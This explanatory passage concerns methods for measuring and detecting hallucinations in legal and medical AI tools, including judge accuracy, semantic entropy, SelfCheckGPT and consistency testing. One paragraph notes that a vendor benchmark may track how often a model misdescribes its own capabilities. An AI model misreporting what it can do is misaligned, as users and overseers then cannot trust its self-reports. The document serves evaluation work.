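To check their judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and grade the claims in ten answers to research questions. The work covered about 120 claims and took around ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. When extracting claims, the software missed none that the students had found, picked up seven that one or both had overlooked, and wrongly included one.

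The two students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The judge's advantage over SAFE here is only six or seven claims from ten answers, so it is suggestive at best, although missing context did cause half of the errors that only SAFE made. All three automatic judges agreed with the consensus at least 94% of the time on whether the source existed.

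For the legal questions, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on existence and 86% on support. The reviewer could see the judge's verdicts, so agreement may be somewhat higher than it would have been with blind grading. Fan and colleagues report no such check for the medical questions, so a hospital would have to do its own.

The model judge was sometimes too strict about content and sometimes too lenient. It rejected a claim citing a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the answer had added sample classroom questions that do not appear in the book. It accepted a claim that a trademark ruling on the name "Fish-Fri" set out a general rule about puns, but the human reviewer found no such rule in the opinion. Much of the disagreement between the two students was similar, because one wanted the source's own terms and the other wanted only the same idea.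 Agreeing on written rules with examples before grading starts would probably prevent some of this disagreement. Model judges may also misread negated statements, so the sample for human review should include some.

An imperfect judge distorts low error rates far more than high ones. Let r be the true rate, m the share of bad claims that the judge misses, and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly fails. Then

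measured rate = r × (1 − m) + (1 − r) × f

Suppose that m and f are both 12%. If 30% of a tool's claims are bad, the measured rate is about 35%, which is close enough for many purposes. If only 1% are bad, the measured rate is about 13%, compared with 12% for a tool with no errors, and nearly all the claims that the judge fails are sound.

HalluHard's rates are high enough that errors of this size would not overturn its main findings. But a developer who wants to show that a medical tool errs on fewer than 1% of claims can't rely on such a judge alone. Nor can they work out m and f from an overall agreement figure such as 87.9%. To estimate them, people have to grade samples of both the claims the judge passed and those it failed. Reviewing only the failures would uncover false alarms but none of the missed errors.

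### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A low rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. If each claim is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n

If 3% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%, chance of containing at least one error. Someone who reads "97% of claims correct" might trust the tool, even though nearly half its answers would contain an error.

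Errors are seldom independent, however. An invented study early in an answer may make five later claims that depend on it wrong. At the same claim error rate, the share of answers containing an error could range from 3%, if every claim in those answers were wrong, to 60%, if no answer contained more than one error. Testers should therefore measure both rates. Which one matters more depends on the use. A lawyer who checks every citation anyway will care about the number of wrong claims, but one serious error may harm a patient who acts on the whole answer.

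OpenAI has published both rates for some of its models. According to AIgazine (2026), which summarised the company's technical report on GPT-5.2, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, the figures were 1.5% and 8.8%. The prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access graded the responses.

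The same model failed on 53.8% of HalluHard without search and on 38.2% with it. Both these results and OpenAI's can be right, because OpenAI counted incorrect claims in everyday conversations, while HalluHard mostly counts claims that the cited sources do not support, on subjects chosen to be difficult. A law firm's research requests are probably more like HalluHard's questions, while a question about ibuprofen from a member of the public is closer to OpenAI's sample.

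Newer models have replaced all of those in the HalluHard paper. OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, gives no HalluHard score. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark" and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%, but it does not explain how the test works or whether the percentages refer to claims or answers. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who observed that the model's technical report does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

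The benchmark may measure how accurately a model describes its own capabilities, rather than facts about the world. OpenAI lists it among its alignment tests and says elsewhere in the announcement that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio between 12.2 and 4.2. If so, the benchmark has little bearing on whether the model will misreport a medical guideline or a court judgment. A hospital or law firm considering a newer model would need to run the claim check on its own questions.

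## Asking the same question many times

A tester who has no source to check a claim against can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. A model that has learned a fact well gives it most of the probability, so the answers agree. If the model is guessing, it spreads the probability over several possibilities, and repeated sampling picks different ones.

### SelfCheckGPT

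*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) turned this idea into a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. The tester asks the model the same question 20 more times at a temperature of 1 and compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. In the version that worked best, the tester asks a language model whether the new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. The sentence "Ibuprofen quadruples the bleeding rate" scores 0.75 if 5 of the 20 new answers support it and 15 do not.

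The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, written by GPT-3, then a leading model. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly false. The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most of the false sentences without flagging many true ones. Random guessing scores 73 out of 100 because 73% of the sentences are false. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5.

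A harder task was to find wholly invented sentences in passages that also contained something accurate. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2 on this, against 29.7 for guessing. The score rose to 65.3 when the software compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of with GPT-3's other answers, so a reliable source, where one exists, is a better check than repeated answers.

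### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, therefore measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. The tester first samples several answers to one question, ten in their main experiments. Software then sorts them into groups. One answer entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "Yes, the risk rises" and "Bleeding becomes more likely" pass this test as answers to the warfarin question. The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups:

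SE = − Σ_k p_k ln p_k

In the simplest version, p_k is the share of the answers that fall into group k. Another version weights the answers by their token probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal. The two versions perform similarly.

Suppose that six of ten answers say ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, three say it does not, and one says the effect depends on the dose. The entropy is

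−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when all ten have different meanings. Because the score applies to the question as a whole, a user who received one of the six correct answers would get the same warning as one who received one of the three wrong answers.

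The software can put answers that agree into separate groups. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 from those that gave 1 October 1998, and so flagged a correct answer. The same could happen if three of the six correct warfarin answers added "by about 80 per cent", because the longer answer entails the shorter one but not the reverse. The split would become 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the entropy would rise to 1.31 nats, even though the answers disagreed no more than before about whether the risk increases. Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which makes this less likely.

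The tests covered six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, on trivia, general knowledge, web searches, arithmetic and the life sciences. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which counts every change of wording as a different answer, averaged 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' internal states.

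In one biomedical example, Llama 2 70B was asked for the function of the protein STARD10, which transports lipids. It answered that STARD10 inhibits the mTOR signalling pathway. When asked again, it gave different answers, describing the protein as a regulator of the cell's skeleton, of genetic recombination and of lipid metabolism. The entropy was high, so the method correctly flagged the answer without anyone needing to know what STARD10 does.

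### Errors that never vary

If all ten answers to the warfarin question say that ibuprofen does not raise the risk, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. The entropy is also 0 if all ten answers are correct, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two cases, even with a hundred answers. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

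*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines such errors precisely. The researchers take the model's most likely answer and draw 15 more at random. If the most likely answer is wrong and all 15 others mean the same as it, the error is self-consistent. According to the summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on those that did not. A self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy, so it can tie with a correct answer but cannot score higher, and the second figure could hardly have exceeded 0.5.

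How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors are steady, which varies greatly between tasks. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that every sample fell into a single group for 39% of wrong answers on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, and for 99% on summaries of financial documents, where semantic entropy was therefore almost useless. Token probabilities partly helped distinguish these errors from correct answers on six of the seven datasets, but many steady errors still looked as confident as correct answers.

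Steady errors can come from misconceptions in the training text, and may also come from post-training. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that steady errors stayed level or increased with model size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. It also cites a test by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions repeatedly. When more than 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time.

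### Two tests from 2026

In a long answer, made-up claims that follow from earlier ones may be especially hard to detect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined this in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote long answers to open questions, and Claude used web search to judge which claims had support. Depending on the model, between 35% and 63% of claims were unsupported. Chakrabarti then measured semantic entropy on the unsupported claims only, comparing the first in a run of such claims with those directly after it.

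To score a claim, the software compared it with 25 separate answers to the same prompt and recorded whether each one supported it, contradicted it or did neither. The entropy over these three outcomes was 28% to 34% lower for later claims than for first claims. In the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were almost four times as many later claims (10,900) as first claims (2,858).

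Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model treats a false statement it has written as given and continues with confidence. That may be right, but the scoring could also explain the result. If a claim is so specific that none of the 25 other answers mentions it, all 25 fall under "neither" and the entropy is 0, the same as for perfect agreement. This would often happen with an invented follow-up detail about an invented trial. SelfCheckGPT, using its yes-or-no question, would give such a claim the maximum score of 1 because no other answer supports it. The experiment left out true claims and reports no AUROC for semantic entropy, so it cannot show how many false claims a given threshold would miss. It does show that low entropy on a late detail in a long answer is poor evidence that the detail is true.

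*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse figures for the original methods. On Mistral-7B's answers to questions from seven public datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 and a comparison in the style of SelfCheckGPT had 0.58. A classifier trained on 31 measures, including semantic entropy and the effect of rewording the question, reached 0.81.

Several features of the design make these numbers hard to interpret:

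- The error rate ranged from 27% on one dataset to 85% on another, and the main result pools them all. A classifier that merely recognised which dataset a question came from would score well above chance. Within single datasets the combined method reached only 0.54 to 0.75, although it also had fewer examples to learn from there.
- Software marked an answer wrong unless a numerical measure of its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.85. A correct answer in a long sentence could fail this test.
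- The classifier had been trained on labelled answers, while the measures it was compared with were used raw. One of these, another form of entropy, had an AUROC of 0.28. Reversing its sign would give 0.72 and make it the best single measure in the comparison.
- The listed sizes of the seven datasets add up to 6,017 questions, not the 7,617 that the paper reports.

The questions, the grading and probably the number of samples changed between Farquhar and colleagues' measurement of 0.79 and the later figure of 0.60, so the drop does not show that semantic entropy has stopped working.

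| Test | Questions | Answers per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Five datasets, scored separately and averaged | 10, temperature 1 | 0.79 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Common misconceptions | 5, temperature 0.7 | 0.58 |
| Bera and colleagues | Seven datasets, pooled | Apparently 5, temperature 0.7 | 0.60 |

Biomedical results are closer to the first row. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) tested a variant of semantic entropy on BioASQ, a set of life-science questions, using ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. The variant's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across four open models.

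Even the combined method of Bera and colleagues performed close to chance on yes-or-no questions (0.54) and on a dataset with many unanswerable questions (0.56), where Mistral made up answers consistently. Guesses on yes-or-no questions can't vary much because there are only two possible answers. A tester could instead ask by how much ibuprofen raises the bleeding rate in patients on anticoagulants, since a model that is guessing will probably produce several different figures.

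Answer length can also inflate a detector's measured performance if wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones and the detector responds to length. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) studied detectors that use a model's internal attention patterns and found that controlling for length lowered their AUROC by up to 0.28. These detectors work differently from semantic entropy, but controlling for length is easy with any method.

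### Samples, temperature and cost

A small number of samples can miss real disagreement among a model's answers. If a model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance that ten samples contain no wrong answer is 0.9^10, or 35%. With 30 samples it is about 4%.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that small samples also understate the entropy itself when it is calculated by counting answers. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the shortfall, (r − 1)/(2n) nats for r groups and n samples. For the warfarin example this is 2/20, or 0.1, so the true value is probably about 1.0 rather than the measured 0.90. The shortfall is larger for tasks with many possible answers. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models wrote formal descriptions of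 computer programs, and average entropy rose from 1.4 bits with 5 samples to 2.8 with 30 and 3.2 with 50. A threshold chosen for 10 samples is therefore wrong for 30.

More samples do not always improve detection much. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of samples from 20 to 4, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Ten samples is a reasonable starting point for short questions, with more for the few where an error would do serious harm.

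Temperature changes the result too. In the earlier example, a model answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1 and 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5. The entropy of that first word falls from 0.50 to 0.22 nats, although the model itself is unchanged. Both original methods sampled at a temperature of 1, which is sensible for testing whether a model is guessing. The tester should use the finished tool's settings to estimate how often users will see conflicting answers.

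Ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one answer, plus the comparisons between them. The software needs 18 entailment checks if all ten answers agree, two for each answer after the first, and 90 if they all differ. The extra computation is easy to accept for a single drug question. Yarin Gal, the semantic entropy paper's senior author, called it "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, in a statement published by the University of Oxford.

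Long answers take much more computation to test. Resampling a whole paragraph doesn't work well, because one version may discuss dosage and the next side effects, so the two differ without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues instead split the text into atomic claims and, for each claim, had a model write six questions that the claim would answer. They asked each question three times, computed the entropy over the three replies and the original claim, and averaged the six results. If the model mostly replied that the answer to a question was unknown or unavailable, they set the entropy for that question to its maximum, so abstaining counted as a warning sign.

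Repeated questioning detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test used 150 claims, 45 of which were false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The main weakness was that some questions missed the obvious part of a claim. The procedure needs 18 extra replies per claim, or 216 for an answer with a dozen claims, so a clinic could reserve it for claims about doses, interactions and contraindications.

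Developers with access to a model's internal states can use a method that needs less computation. Yao and colleagues trained a small classifier to read those states during a single answer, using under 2% of the computation needed to generate the answer. It scored 0.81 to 0.86 on BioASQ after training on similar questions, but a version designed to transfer to new subjects scored 0.72 to 0.78 when trained on general knowledge alone. Users of commercial legal or medical tools usually cannot see the internal states.

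### When to send an answer to a person

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a "safety gate" in clinical work, which would release answers with low entropy and send the rest to a clinician. No universal threshold exists, because the score depends on the questions, the number of samples and the temperature. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples to get a score between 0 and 1. The warfarin example then scores 0.90/2.30, or 0.39. The scaled score is easier to read, but a clinic still has to set the threshold using its own questions with known answers.

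Suppose a tool answers 1,000 such questions and gets 100 wrong, and that 60 of the errors vary when the question is repeated and 40 do not. At some threshold the gate stops 50 of the varying errors along with 90 correct answers. Clinicians review those 140 answers, and the other 860 contain 50 errors, so the error rate among released answers falls from 10% to 5.8%. A perfect detector of disagreement would stop all 60 varying errors and no correct answers, but 40 of the 940 released answers, or 4.3%, would still be wrong, so the clinic needs another kind of check to get below that rate.

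The gate is still useful if staff would otherwise review answers at random. In this example, more than a third of the answers it sends them are wrong, compared with a tenth of all answers. But clinicians may take a low score as confirmation that an answer is correct, and read the released answers less carefully.

### Asking a second model

A second model can judge whether the first model's answers agree. Manakul and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than having the first model judge its own answers. With four samples, the correlation with human ratings was 0.76 when ChatGPT compared GPT-3's answers and 0.73 when GPT-3 compared its own. But ChatGPT still had only GPT-3's answers to compare, so it would usually miss an error that GPT-3 repeated across them.

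Judging GPT-3's text by other models' token probabilities worked worse than using GPT-3's own. Some of the other models did little better than guessing, perhaps because they assigned low probability to GPT-3's style even where its facts were right. Chakrabarti had more success comparing small Qwen3 models with a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-14B. The amount by which the small models gave their own words a higher probability than Qwen3-14B did separated unsupported from supported claims with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. This method requires token probabilities from both models, and it is unclear whether it detects more than semantic entropy, for which there is no matching figure.

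The simplest way to use a second model is to ask it the same question. This can expose an error that the first model makes every time, provided the second model does not share it. Suppose two models each answer 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly every time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of the questions, so comparing their answers reveals 95% of the first model's errors. If the second model shares 60% of those errors, the comparison reveals only 40%.

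Two models are unlikely to make independent errors, since they learn from much of the same text and pick up the same misconceptions. A tester can measure the overlap by running both on questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. Models from different developers are probably a better pair than two versions of one model, but the measured overlap matters more than who developed them. When the two disagree, someone still has to find out which is right. A majority vote among three models would not reliably identify the right answer, because two of them may have learned the same error.

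## Rewording the question and asking logically linked ones

If a model answers "no" to the warfarin question every time, and a second model makes the same mistake, changing the question might expose the error, but repeating it will not. A tester can reword the question or reorder the options without changing the meaning, and the answer should stay the same. A tester can also ask several questions whose answers constrain one another, such as the chance of a serious bleed within 30 days and within 90 days. If the model gives 4% for 30 days and 3% for 90, even a tester without medical knowledge can see that at least one figure is wrong.

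Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits it to the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and says it suits programs whose correct output is unknown or impractical to determine. The tester runs the program on one input and on a second input derived from it, then checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, a route planner should find the same distance from A to B as from B to A if all the roads are two-way.

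In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 such relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same group, reports an average failure rate of 18%, with up to 80% for individual relations. It also notes that false alarms are hard to avoid because language is ambiguous, so the 18% is not the models' error rate.

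### Stable scores and unstable answers

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions and varied the form of the prompt. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they put the options in 20 orders. Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy stayed at about 35%, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point, yet the model changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions. They took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so random sampling cannot explain the changes.

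If a new order turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. Earlier researchers had looked only at accuracy and concluded that the form of the prompt hardly mattered.

Ganesh and colleagues use two measures. Ambiguity describes a whole set of questions, and self-consistency describes a single question:

ambiguity = questions whose answer changes under at least one prompt / all questions

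self-consistency = 1 − Pr(two randomly chosen prompts give different answers)

Ambiguity grows with the number of prompts. If each order had an independent 5% chance of producing a stray answer, 20 orders would produce at least one on 64% of the questions (1 − 0.95^20). The 61% for Llama2-13B-Chat could therefore come from a model whose answers seldom change, and it isn't comparable with a figure from a test that used two orders.

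Self-consistency is higher when a model gives an occasional stray answer than when it switches constantly. If 18 of 20 orders produce one answer and two produce another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With a 17–3 split, it is about 0.75. Ganesh and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8, so they would count the question with the 18–2 split as stable and the other as unstable.

They then sort questions into three groups: stable and right, stable and wrong, and unstable. A question can be unstable even if the model gets it right under the standard prompt, because a user who phrases it differently may get a wrong answer. On Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, typical accuracy was 25–30%, but the models were stably right on only 15–20% of the questions. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as one would expect from a test of common misconceptions, while Med-HALT had many more unstable answers.

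One Med-HALT question concerned a woman 28 weeks pregnant and a test for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B switched between answers when the options were reordered. Its instruction-tuned version, Llama3-8B-Instruct, kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, over amoxicillin. Shuffling the options would reveal the fault in Llama3-8B but not the one in Llama3-8B-Instruct, although consistently recommending tetracycline is probably more dangerous.

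These results have clear limits. The models date from 2021 to 2024. An accuracy of 35% is not far above the 20–25% expected from guessing among four or five options, and a model that is mostly guessing will give unstable answers. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, whereas patients and lawyers usually ask open ones.

Part of the instability comes from a bias towards certain answer positions. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a medical language model chose option A in 45.9% of its answers, although A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions. Answers can also change when only the unlikely options move. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested questions with 20 options, of which only three were serious candidates. Rearranging only the other 17 changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, about as many as rearranging the three candidates (14.0%).

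### What detectors and retrieval do under rewording

Ganesh and colleagues also tested four simple hallucination detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts the model once about whether its chosen answer is correct. For each model, they compared each detector's average scores for right and wrong answers, and then for stable and unstable ones. Across the four detectors and three sets of questions, the difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the difference between right and wrong answers in six of 12. On TruthfulQA, no detector separated right answers from wrong ones.

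They conclude that these techniques detect consistency rather than correctness. That is slightly too strong, since half of the comparisons showed a difference in correctness, though a significant difference between averages doesn't establish how well a detector sorts individual answers. Still, the result fits semantic entropy's tendency to miss errors that a model repeats consistently, so a good detector score is mainly evidence that the model's answers are stable.

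Retrieval reduced the number of errors overall but introduced a new source of instability. The tests used two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, with ten paraphrases of each question. Some questions that the models had got wrong every time became unstable, and a smaller number went from unstable to wrong every time. The search system, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the question. If a patient writes "blood thinner" instead of "warfarin", such a system may return a different page, and the model may then give a different answer.

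The search returned different documents most often for the unstable questions. This association supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because an obscure question could cause both problems. The researchers also didn't check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. A retrieval tool that matches meanings instead of words may give more consistent results.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the documents are fixed. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Wallace (2026) gave models the same expert-selected medical documents and varied whether the patient's question was framed positively or negatively and whether it used technical or plain language. The positive or negative framing still influenced which way the answers leaned. To find out where the instability arises, a tester can run each rewording twice, once with search on and once with the documents fixed.

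### Newer models

Most studies that repeat this test on newer models report only accuracy. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, shuffled the options of 100 medical exam questions for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For three of the four, any effect on accuracy was within five percentage points. *SurgiQ* (2026) found small changes for most of the 35 models it tested on surgical questions. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models and found that option order mattered mainly for smaller models and for Grok 4.

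Accuracy is more informative when it is high. Any question that a model gets right in both orders has the same answer in both, so

share of answers that changed ≤ error rate in the first order + error rate in the second

If a model gets 95% right in each order, at most 10% of its answers can have changed. At 35% accuracy, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless. The strongest models are probably much steadier on exam questions than Llama2-13B-Chat was, because they get most of them right. Their exam accuracy gives no such assurance about the hard questions that experts bring to a legal or medical tool.

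Studies that counted changed answers still found many. Two of these studies concern models that read medical images. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers breast X-rays, and *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers microscope slides of tissue.

| Test | Change | Effect on accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consider, Then Choose*, Qwen3-8B | 20 options shuffled | not compared here | 17.8% |
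| *Consider, Then Choose*, Gemma 4 12B | 20 options shuffled | not compared here | 11.0% |
| *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, four systems | Question paraphrased | none detected | 8–23% |
| *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, breast density | Question reworded | −5.4 to +1.8 points | 3–38% |

In the mammography test, most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. Like gains and losses that cancel out, these changes leave accuracy the same even though the answers are unstable.

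Consistency across rewordings matters even where no answer key exists. US judges often interpret a contract by asking how ordinary speakers would understand its words, and the federal judge Kevin Newsom has asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 invented disputes, using nine forms of the question. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under all nine forms in only 5 disputes. In 63 others, one form led to a different conclusion from the rest, and in 57, two forms did.

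Those counts overstate the effect of rewording alone. Several forms contained a negation or asked whether the model disagreed with a statement, which is a separate difficulty. The models were also mostly small and open, and many had no post-training. Even without the four forms that caused the most trouble, the models were unanimous on only 33% of the items. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party to a dispute tries different wordings until the model supports its side.

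### Rewordings that change the meaning

A changed answer counts as a fault only if the two questions mean the same thing, and questions that look like paraphrases may not. For example, a doctor might answer "yes" to "Does ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin?" but "not always" to "Is it unsafe to take ibuprofen with warfarin?", since a short course under supervision may be acceptable.

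Small differences in meaning between two wordings may account for some published failures. PSF-Med (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed the fewest answers. The type of rewording that changed the most included rewriting "Is there X?" as "Is there any sign of X?" The benchmark treats these two questions as equivalent, but a radiologist who sees a faint shadow could reasonably say there is a sign of pneumonia without saying there is pneumonia.

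Shuffling the answer options can also change a question's meaning, though it seems safer than rewording. An option that reads "both A and B" may refer to different answers once the others move. The tester should remove such questions or replace the letters with the answers they stand for.

Two experts should judge whether the questions in each pair mean the same thing before they see the model's answers, because a surprising answer may tempt them to find a difference. The tester also needs a control group of questions repeated word for word. Suppose the answer changes for 15 of 100 reworded questions, and the experts reject 4 of those 15 pairs and 6 of the other 85. The answer then changes in 11 of the 90 remaining pairs, or 12%. If 3% of answers change when the wording stays the same, random variation probably accounts for about a quarter of that 12%.

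### Questions tied together by logic

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, provide a general framework for both kinds of test. It consists of a condition P on the questions and a condition Q on the answers. If questions x_1, …, x_n satisfy P, then their true answers must satisfy Q. A model f fails if

P(x_1, …, x_n) holds but Q(f(x_1), …, f(x_n)) does not

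For a rewording, P is "these questions mean the same thing" and Q is "the answers are equal". Other conditions allow the answers to differ but rule out certain combinations. The table applies some of these conditions to law and medicine, including transitivity and mutual exclusivity, two types from *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026).

| Rule | Questions | Answers that cannot all be true |
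|---|---|---|
| Ordering | How likely is a serious bleed within 30 days? Within 90 days? | 4%, 3% |
| Transitivity | Is ibuprofen an NSAID? Do all NSAIDs raise the bleeding risk with warfarin? Does ibuprofen? | Yes, yes, no |
| Mutual exclusivity | Does English law alone govern this contract? Does French law alone govern it? | Yes, yes |

Fluri and colleagues tested whether a more serious criminal record could make GPT-3.5-turbo more lenient in bail decisions. They took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten variants of each, five more serious and five less serious, by changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. They then had the model decide whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), a worse record led to a more lenient answer.

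Most of these were partial reversals, such as a move from "no" to "undecided". Only ten were outright switches between "yes" and "no". At a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0, the total fell to 21 and the outright switches to two. The test also made ten comparisons for each suspect, any of which could reveal a fault, so the rate per comparison was lower than 5%. Still, a defendant should never be better off for having committed more crimes, and the test found cases where one was, without anyone having to decide who deserved bail.

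But the rule depends on a legal judgment. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead of the more usual question of whether a suspect will reoffend, because they considered the rule less certain for reoffending. In medicine, more of a risk factor doesn't always mean more risk, so an expert should approve each ordering rule before the tester uses it.

Their other legal test used a classifier built on legal-BERT, an older kind of language model that reads text but doesn't write it. The classifier predicted with about 82% accuracy whether the facts of a case showed a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the classifier weighted most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions and only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

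The researchers needed access to the classifier's internal weights to find that fact. A tester without that access can ask a lawyer which fact is likely to decide the case and reword that fact. Random rewording would have made this classifier look far more reliable than it was.

The paraphrases may explain part of the result. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote them, and the researchers checked that the meaning had not changed. But in a sample in the paper, "applicant", the court's term, becomes "petitioner", and in one version a village becomes a town. Unfamiliar vocabulary could have pushed the classifier towards "violation", which would fit the lopsided pattern. Sensitivity to vocabulary would still be a fault, but a different one from misunderstanding the fact.

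### Passing one check says little about the others

Fluri and colleagues also had GPT-4 forecast future events, and tried to make it more consistent by instructing it to consider the opposite question before answering. Large contradictions between a question and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs. Those between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of a rule about conditional probabilities rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only about five questions, too few to show that the instruction did harm, but the improvement on negated questions didn't extend to the other two checks.

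In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini several linked questions and adjusted its forecasts to agree with one another. This improved results on the consistency checks targeted by the adjustment, but did not reliably improve results on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts.

Newer models also pass some consistency tests and fail others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But when a probability should have moved steadily in one direction as a factor increased, they got 29% and 33% of the comparisons the wrong way round, respectively. A developer who reports that a model passes "consistency tests" should therefore say which ones. If the developer trained the model on those tests, the tester needs to use different ones.

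Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on questions with known probabilities. In one, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from the evidence how likely it is that a particular newspaper is careful. The correct chance of closure is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, and the chance that it is careful is 25.8%. The overall chance must therefore be

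0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these figures in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one implied by its other answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than two percentage points on average. All seven models passed the simplest check, that the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, but several failed this harder comparison.

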